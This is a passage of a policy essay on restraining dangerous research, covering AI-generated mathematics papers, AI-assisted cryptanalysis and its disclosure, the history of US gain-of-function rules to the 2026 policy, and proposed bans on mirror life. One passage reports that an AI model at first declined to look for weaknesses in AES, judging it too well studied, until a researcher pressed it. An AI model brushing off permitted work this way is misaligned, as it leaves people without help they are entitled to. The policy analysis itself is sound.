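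The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. In late November Infobae still reported only three withdrawals. That is a small share of the 722 papers, but the count depends on how closely experts have read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well.

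The manuscripts are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a veto on asking those questions would not have applied to any person, because no person asked them.

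Prepublication review like that of 1981 could not keep up with this much output. An Anthropic model found an improved attack on a weakened cipher in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At that rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take one person about 120 years. The figure should be lower in practice, because those researchers were not cryptographers and Lean can do much of the checking. But a security reviewer must also judge how others could use a theorem.

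The refuted hypothesis shows how difficult that is. By 21 November, less than four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the cryptographer Nigel Smart had prompted ChatGPT to derive from the announced result a theoretical attack on a problem that underlies some modern encryption. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, disclaims any practical attack, and the derivation depends on the earlier proofs being right. A reviewer in October might have foreseen the connection, but suppressing the theorem for that reason would also have hidden the refutation of an assumption that, by Anthropic's estimate, more than 800 published papers had used.

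### Results disclosed in part

In March 2026 Google published a cryptanalytic result without the method. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic, using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. They withheld the attack's designs, called circuits, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a claim is true without revealing why. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let outsiders verify the resource estimates without seeing sensitive details of the attack.

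Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof of an apparently better attack by exploiting bugs in Google's proof software. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the firm had made no quantum discovery, and Google fixed the bugs without having to change its scientific claims. The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, combined ideas from Google's earlier papers and published circuits that needed similar resources.

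Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement, had expected this. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) argues that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, reveals that a solution exists, and shows criminals or spies whom to coerce. He now favours open publication. His own example supports secrecy slightly more than he does, since two months can be useful to someone who only needs to install an update.

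Knowing that a solution exists may matter even more to people using AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model at first responded that AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, was too well studied to yield anything new. A researcher with no expertise in cryptography told it to keep trying, and it found a way to make the best attacks on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster. An announcement of such a success would give other users a reason to be just as persistent.

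The same work included an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July. It also outlined attacks on other weakened ciphers then, but held back the details for further checking. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the delay before publication did little harm.

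Anthropic's next disclosure went less smoothly, because secrecy about a harmless result caused alarm that the result itself would not have. On 16 November Anthropic gave several cryptographers a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind two US encryption standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that RSA had been broken. When Anthropic published the attack on 30 November, it proved far too slow to use against real systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new group of independent cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, though the group expected improvements. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why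 it had been left to people like him to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

### If an AI broke a common cipher

Suppose an AI system found a way to break a widely used cipher quickly on ordinary computers. A veto could try to prevent the computation, the disclosure of the method, or its use.

Preventing the computation would require someone to notice it. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, and the person directing it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Limits on computing power aimed at training large models would not cover a job of that size. An AI company could refuse to do cryptanalysis for its customers, but that would also turn away people who test ciphers before anyone relies on them. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. If hostile intelligence agencies ignored a ban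 that everyone else obeyed, only they would be looking for such flaws. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make it trustworthy (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

Preventing disclosure is better justified, because people need time to replace the cipher, but they may need years. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems against quantum computers, and until 2035 to finish the transition. If a secret lasts two months and the urgent replacements take four years, secrecy covers about 4% of the time needed. An emergency would speed up the work, especially in systems designed to let operators swap ciphers. Even then, a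 new cipher would not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

Defenders also need to know what to replace. Cryptography has no equivalent of the rule that makes nuclear weapons data secret from the start, so the US government depends largely on cooperation from AI companies. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without naming the systems. They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, though the NSA did not claim in its guidance that anyone had broken them. Attackers learn little from such a broad warning, but a hospital or a bank can't tell from it which of its systems to fix first.

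A ban on using an attack works well only when the attack needs rare equipment. Governments could watch the few organisations able to build a large quantum computer, but they could not watch everyone with a laptop. Reading other people's messages without authority is already a crime in most countries, but an eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's system. The most likely users would be intelligence agencies, and governments would have to forbid them from doing the work they were created to do.

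The NSA would be a poor sole judge of how long to keep a break secret, because it gains from reading foreign messages while the flaw remains. The AI company has conflicts of interest too, since a spectacular result is good publicity and a frightening one could bring regulation. An independent group such as CIRG could set a publication date when it first received the result, and require anyone who wanted a longer delay to justify it. CIRG can currently only advise, and a company that found a break would not have to consult it.

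## Gain-of-function research, from the 2011 flu papers to the 2026 funding ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism, often a pathogen, new or stronger properties. Virologists use it to learn which changes could let a virus start a pandemic, and their critics fear that an accident or theft involving a modified virus could start one. Governments have more chances to intervene here than in cryptography, because making a more dangerous virus takes a laboratory, live samples and usually a grant, whereas an attack on a cipher is complete once someone has written it down. Since 2011, officials and scientists have tried to restrain gain-of-function work at almost every stage from the grant application to the printed paper.

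### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Both had NIH funding. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

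That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a request and had no power to enforce it. Its plan also required sharing the full methods with flu researchers who had a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

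The board reversed itself in March, after reading revised manuscripts. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's new version showed that his virus was less lethal to laboratory animals than early reports had suggested. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, about six months after the board's request.

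The request came too late to do much more than that. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and referees had read both manuscripts. Two laboratories had also reached similar results, so suppressing one paper would have achieved little unless the other journal agreed to suppress its paper too.

The researchers' own restraint lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work, but they didn't resume until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* (February 2013). Like the signatories of the Berg letter, they were a small group who could have done the experiments themselves, and no breach came to light. However, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their most controversial experiments, so they gave up less than Berg had.

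The Dutch government tried a different kind of veto, using export controls. It decided that sending Fouchier's revised manuscript to an American journal would export sensitive technology, so he needed a licence under European Union rules on dual-use goods. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus still challenged the requirement in court, citing the rules' exemptions for basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court held that neither exemption covered the paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish. Kawaoka faced no such demand, since American export rules generally exempt research intended for open publication.

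### Lists, pauses and reviews

The United States meanwhile wrote rules for dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. The version for universities, released in September 2014, required federally funded scientists working with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins to alert their institutions to possible misuse, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported. A scientist can check a list in seconds, but it leaves out whatever its compilers did not think of. The 2014 list omitted SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had already killed hundreds of people, according to Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014).

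Three weeks later the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. The pause, which lasted until December 2017, at first halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. It worked fairly well as a veto because the scientists it affected depended on the NIH, but it did not bind anyone with another source of money.

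The framework that replaced it in 2017 required the Department of Health and Human Services to review proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Funding agencies chose which proposals to refer, and they referred only a handful in the first five years. The department did not name its reviewers. After COVID-19 appeared, the review process became a bitter political issue because the NIH had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan that critics argued the department should have reviewed. Nobody has settled whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.

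In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter policy that combined the dual-use rules with the pandemic framework. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that institutions receiving any federal money for life science were to apply similar oversight to their privately funded scientists. Work on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. An opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called these the clearest rules in the world for such science, but urged Congress to extend them to all research regardless of who paid and to regulate AI and other computational tools. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it the day before.

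### The order of May 2025

Executive Order 14292 required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. NIH's *Implementation Update* of 18 June 2025 ended support for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support everywhere else. NIH refused to consider exceptions, and gave grant holders 12 days to check their own projects for any such research the agency had missed.

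To count as dangerous under the order, research had to seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe resistant to a useful drug, and be capable of causing significant consequences for society. Ordinary microbiology often involves altered or resistant microbes, so without the second condition, a study of why an antibiotic has stopped working could qualify.

The first suspensions suggest that officials did not give that condition much weight. Treatment Action Group (2025), a New York organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, examined the suspended awards after *Science*, *Nature* and *The Washington Post* reported on them. The NIH had suspended more than 40, and the group counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Officials had flagged twelve of these for drug resistance. Most of the tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find genes that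 help the bacterium resist drugs or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

The group also cited the *Post*'s finding that Matthew Memoli, the NIH's deputy director, had overruled agency experts who considered nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. A letter from Memoli to the White House listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group is an interested party, but many others shared its complaint. In a letter led by the American microbiologists' society, 40 organisations protested that the suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM, 2025). Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it may also lead to deaths, though nobody can say how many these grants would have prevented.

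Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control of gain-of-function work, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts called its wording vague and too broad.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The order allowed 120 days for writing the new policy, which came out more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, though the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the dual-use rules, the 2017 framework and the 2024 policy. It bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also seriously harm society.

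The seven outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting a useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs and other interventions, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
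- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Most of these categories go back to a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, as the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The outright ban and the absence of a pathogen list are new. Any microbe can fall under the policy, so institutions with federal life science funding must check all their biological research against it. The ban also covers work with a substantial risk of producing a dangerous outcome, while the 2025 order covered only work that sought or achieved one.

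Research that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes can still get federal money after a review. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, and excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. An experiment is therefore unrestricted if a dangerous result is highly unlikely, subject to review if it is more likely than that, and forbidden if the risk is substantial. The policy doesn't define these boundaries with numbers, so two virologists who agreed that an experiment had a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible could still disagree about whether the government may fund it.

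Two other passages are hard to reconcile with the rest. The introduction rules out the most dangerous work "in any circumstance", but according to a footnote, the benefits of research on medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. And applicants for reviewable research must submit a risk mitigation plan, which the definitions describe as "not a plan on how to allow" dangerous or potentially dangerous work. Taken literally, that would leave reviewers nothing to approve. It probably means that applicants must redesign the experiment until the danger is gone.

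#### Who reviews the work, and what happens to those who get it wrong

The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts assess its risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends the assessment to a single government-wide panel, the independent third-party review body, which should respond within 90 days. Its members are to be officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. They may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was in neither category. But the funding agencies set up the review body and make the final decision, so it is less independent of them than of the scientists.

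It could also be busy. It would have to decide about four awards a week if all of the more than 210 that the NIH had suspended or flagged by July 2025 reached it in one year.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and eligibility for federal life science money for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. When that happens, the scientist must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Institutions must also accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that this wording could expose them to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its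 losses from anyone who obtained money by false statements.

These penalties make it safer to report too much than too little. Suppose a review delays a project by six months, while a missed report risks five years without federal money. A scientist who cared only about time without funding would ask for a review whenever the chance of being punished for not asking exceeded 10%. Many would choose a different subject instead, and records of vetoed research would not include the projects they dropped.

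#### Privately funded research

The ban applies only to federal money. An institution that receives federal life science funding must look for dangerous work that others pay for and report it to its main federal funder every year. The government "strongly encourages" the institution to stop such work but does not order it to. For company or foundation laboratories with no federal money, the government only encourages similar oversight and warns that refusing may affect future funding. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation.

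Other countries can still decide for themselves. In November, governments were negotiating rules for sharing pathogens in Geneva. Patnaik (2026), writing from there in *Beyond Fauci*, said that oversight was still overwhelmingly national and fragmented.

### Conflicting deadlines

The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but its section on implementation gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists 120 days for the guidance and 90 for the review body. Galen Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, gives the same periods but counts them from the policy's release. If the periods run from the date on the policy, the review body was due on 18 October and the guidance on 17 November, or on 16 January 2027 if agencies have 180 days.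 CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected time of implementation.

The NIH is keeping flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. News searches up to December 2026 found no guidance, no list of foreign entities of concern and no names of reviewers, although agencies may have acted without press coverage. Any tuberculosis project still suspended from July 2025 had by then waited about 17 months for the government to decide whether it was dangerous.

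Meanwhile, the NIH has proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar meeting. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

### Too broad and too weak

The American Society for Microbiology objects mainly to the breadth of the new definitions. It argued that shutting down the categories of research they describe would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

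The government replies that its policy does not prohibit developing vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that everyone involved must assess the risks and take responsibility for them. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, promises a "single, clear standard" to replace complex and subjective policies.

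The new standard is certainly a single one, but it is less clear than what it replaced, because "substantial risk" is at least as subjective as anything in the earlier rules, and their list of 15 pathogens was not subjective at all. Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned against risky virology, defends the standard better by arguing that no list can cover everything biologists might do, so people have to judge some cases. Reviewing potentially dangerous work may also prevent a repeat of the tuberculosis suspensions, since scientists would get a hearing, which they did not get under the 2025 notice. But that depends on the guidance and the reviewers, and the officials who suspended those grants also had expert reviewers, some of whom they reportedly overruled.

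Other critics think the controls are too weak. The molecular biologist Alina Chan, quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, wants a binding standard "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers doing the work" and the agencies that fund it. Senator Rand Paul has introduced several bills for an independent agency to review risky projects before any federal department funds them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. His bills would not cover privately funded research, which Chan considers one of the main dangers.

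Someone could consistently agree with both groups, because the policy covers many kinds of experiment but binds only people who depend on federal money. A law with a narrower definition that applied to every laboratory would spare most tuberculosis research and still cover a private company that set out to make a pandemic virus.

### Designing an agent without making it

The policy restricts laboratory work more than computation. Its usual rules apply if a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. But "purely computational" research, including the design of new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". A federally funded scientist could therefore ask an AI system to design a more transmissible virus without breaking the policy, which would apply only if the scientist proposed to make the virus.

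There are good reasons for the exemption. A design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and many designs would not work. The same models also help people develop vaccines. They might even replace some dangerous experiments if they could predict which changes in a wild virus should worry health officials, but scientists would often need the forbidden experiment to check the prediction. A ban on computation would also be harder to enforce than one on laboratory work, and might be open to challenge under the First Amendment.

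The exemption is still risky because a reliable design for a pandemic virus would be an "information hazard", which the policy includes in its definition of serious harm to society. Making the virus would take skill and equipment, but not the large industry that a hydrogen bomb requires. If one group designed an agent by computer and a laboratory without federal funding made it, neither step would violate the funding ban. Criminal law on biological weapons and the existing rules for listed pathogens might still apply, and a supplier that screened DNA orders might stop the work.

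The exception for entities of concern has little to do with how dangerous a computation is. Because the policy counts bioinformatics as life science, federal money cannot support even a harmless genome analysis that involves a listed foreign institute, though an entirely American team may still design a dangerous virus. The exception makes sense as a way of keeping research from rival countries, but it does not make the research safer.

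AI also complicates the duty to notice when an experiment becomes dangerous. The policy relies on a lead scientist continuously judging the work. In a self-driving laboratory, software might choose and run the next experiment before that scientist has looked at the last one. The prospect of losing five years' funding is a good reason to limit in advance what the software may try, and to make it stop for approval at those limits.

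Purely computational research is subject only to monitoring under the policy. The White House science office is to convene officials from several agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. The policy sets no deadline for their first meeting and gives them no power to stop a project.

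## Mirror life, a ban proposed before the thing exists

The July 2026 policy also denies federal money for mirror organisms, living things whose molecules would be mirror images of those in nature. No laboratory has ever made one, and when scientists asked for the prohibition, they thought nobody would be able to for at least a decade. The bird flu dispute, by contrast, began after two laboratories had made the viruses.

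### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. The two have the same atoms and bonds, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. How molecules in a cell interact depends largely on their shape, so one with the wrong handedness doesn't fit its partners. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, says "My left glove won't fit my right hand" in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

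If every molecule in a bacterium were replaced with its mirror image, the parts would still fit together, and the cell should work like the original as long as it had suitable food. Evolution can't produce such a cell, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways scientists might make one. They could learn to assemble an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts and then repeat the process with mirror parts, or engineer an ordinary bacterium to make mirror molecules and convert it in stages.

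Chemists can already make large working mirror proteins and mirror DNA thousands of units long. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, nicknamed SpudCell, that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. SpudCell is not alive in the usual sense, and nobody has combined the work on synthetic cells with the work on mirror molecules.

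### The warning of December 2024

Adamala and 37 other scientists published their warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They argued that immune systems might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. To mount a full response, immune cells cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin, gut and lungs of healthy animals, whose defences then clear them. Mirror bacteria that got through might multiply instead, so they could infect many species without being adapted to any of them.

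Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, since they could not use most of the sugars and amino acids in nature. But *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so its mirror version could too, and engineers could add the ability to digest ordinary glucose. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans. They thought this possibility, though far from a prediction, was enough to conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe.

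They did not think containment would solve the problem. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but mutation or human error might defeat the safeguard, and anyone who obtained the bacteria could engineer it out. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but not whole ecosystems.

As early as 1992, when chemists made the first mirror protein, others wrote to *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Researchers kept going, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to Adamala and others for work towards mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended the workshop that recommended the work, recalled that "everybody" thought it was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist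 attended.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how opinion changed. In 2022, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence, and failed. Adamala and Glass signed the warning, and in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* they explained that they do not ask for bans "often or lightly". Their change of mind doesn't prove the biology right, but self-interest is an unlikely explanation for it, because they gave up a project they had wanted to pursue.

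### From a warning to a funding ban

In 2025 several groups supported the warning. Participants at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though nobody has the power to enforce one. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and, according to the United Nations University, proposed a global forum to define red lines.

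Funders have gone further than governments in most countries. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. The British public funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. An American company could still legally try to create a mirror bacterium with its own money.

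In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a fuller plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention has to come before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment and defence might be impossible afterwards. They want the United States to start with China, share risk assessments openly, and commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. They think secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills exist around the world, and destabilising because a hidden programme would look like a weapons programme.

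### How far back to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate wants work on individual mirror molecules to continue. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and its immune system tends to ignore them, which is useful in a drug. Etelcalcetide, a medicine for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, is made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Adamala and colleagues therefore propose no new limits on this work. They would forbid making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and would consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA.

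The main dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Adamala would stop short of making one because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living organism. He wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemists can. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, could accept mirror ribosomes outside cells if nobody ever took the next step toward a mirror cell. But that condition would bind only the people who agreed to it, and others could copy the ribosome.

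According to *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which covers a National Academies workshop held in September 2025, Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. He thought it might let a mixture of purified parts copy itself, and that someone could then put the mixture inside a membrane. Other participants asked how many obstacles would remain after that. If Adamala is right, a ban on only the full set of mirror proteins would come too late, because a working mirror ribosome could make them.

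*A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) proposes "evidence gates", milestones at which researchers would have to stop for a review. Kalra and colleagues doubt that rules that adapt as the science advances can offer much protection, because there are few reliable early warnings. A gate helps only if a lot of work remains after it and the people who reach it tell someone. Zhu thinks a lot of work would remain after a mirror ribosome was built, but Adamala disagrees, and neither can settle the question without building one.

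### The case against a ban

Several scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Ellington, despite his suggestion about the ribosome, told Ornes that mirror organisms rank "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Others point out that glycans, the carbohydrates on cell surfaces, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, including on pathogens, and that immune systems recognise both. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. These points weaken the claim that a mirror bacterium would be invisible to the immune system, but they don't show that the body could clear an infection.

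People who oversee laboratories are also unsure. Gillum and colleagues polled about 125 participants, many of them biosafety officials, at a workshop in Washington in October 2025. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 27% were in favour, 31% were against and 42% were undecided. More than a third did not know how risky creating mirror life would be, and another third thought it very or extremely risky. The organisers still listed opposition to creating mirror organisms as a point of consensus. The poll does not show a consensus, though some participants may have disapproved of the work without wanting a ban, or changed their minds during the day.

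A badly defined ban could also stop useful chemistry. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that human cloning bans in the 1990s often covered pure laboratory work, although the concern was reproductive cloning. She also argued that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is effectively a prohibition. Adamala and colleagues do give a criterion, compelling evidence of safety, but nobody can directly test how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without making one. Their moratorium might therefore last indefinitely even if there were no danger. Indirect evidence could still weaken the case for it, for example if immune cells responded normally to mirror versions of bacterial proteins and other components.

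GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, asks "Who funds the science, and who funds the alarm?" Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to the effective altruism movement and now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including mirror life, from 2019. It also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of eleven authors of the *Science* warning. The Fund requested the National Academies workshop and helped pay for the one in Washington.

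The funding may explain why this hypothetical danger has had so many meetings while others have had none, but it is a much less convincing reason to reject the warning. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for the research, and plenty of disagreement was reported at the workshops the Fund supported. Scientists who want to protect their own research on mirror molecules also have an interest. Still, a public agency with no stake in either side should pay for the next tests, because sceptics would accept the results more readily.

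### A comparatively easy veto

A ban on creating a mirror organism gives up little, even if the risk is very uncertain. The organism's main proposed use is to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic affecting people, animals and crops together would easily outweigh that benefit.

The ban would also restrain few people. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria, and suggest that a concerted effort to speed up the work would cost $500 million to $1 billion. No company sells a product that depends on the organism, no patients are waiting for it, and several of the scientists best placed to make it have asked for the ban. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman contrast this with nuclear weapons, which the United States had already used by the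 time the United Nations took up the problem in January 1946.

A single group could still break the veto. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people might reject the warnings, trust their own containment or want a weapon. The first two are examples of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Glass imagines a drug company promising that its mirror life is completely safe, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

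#### How AI could shorten the lead time

Most experts put mirror life ten to thirty years away. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that an AI model more capable than any available at the time could shorten that considerably. AI might help by designing enzymes, finding a simpler ribosome that chemists could make more easily, or working out why a synthetic cell fails to divide. People would still have to make and combine the parts, so AI might save much less time than it would in mathematics. But if AI also cut the cost, more groups would be able to try.

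Diplomacy might be too slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 24 years after that first UN resolution. A mirror life treaty that took as long could come too late even if AI didn't speed up the research, and almost certainly would if AI halved the time available. Commitments by funders are weaker than a treaty, but they can take effect immediately.

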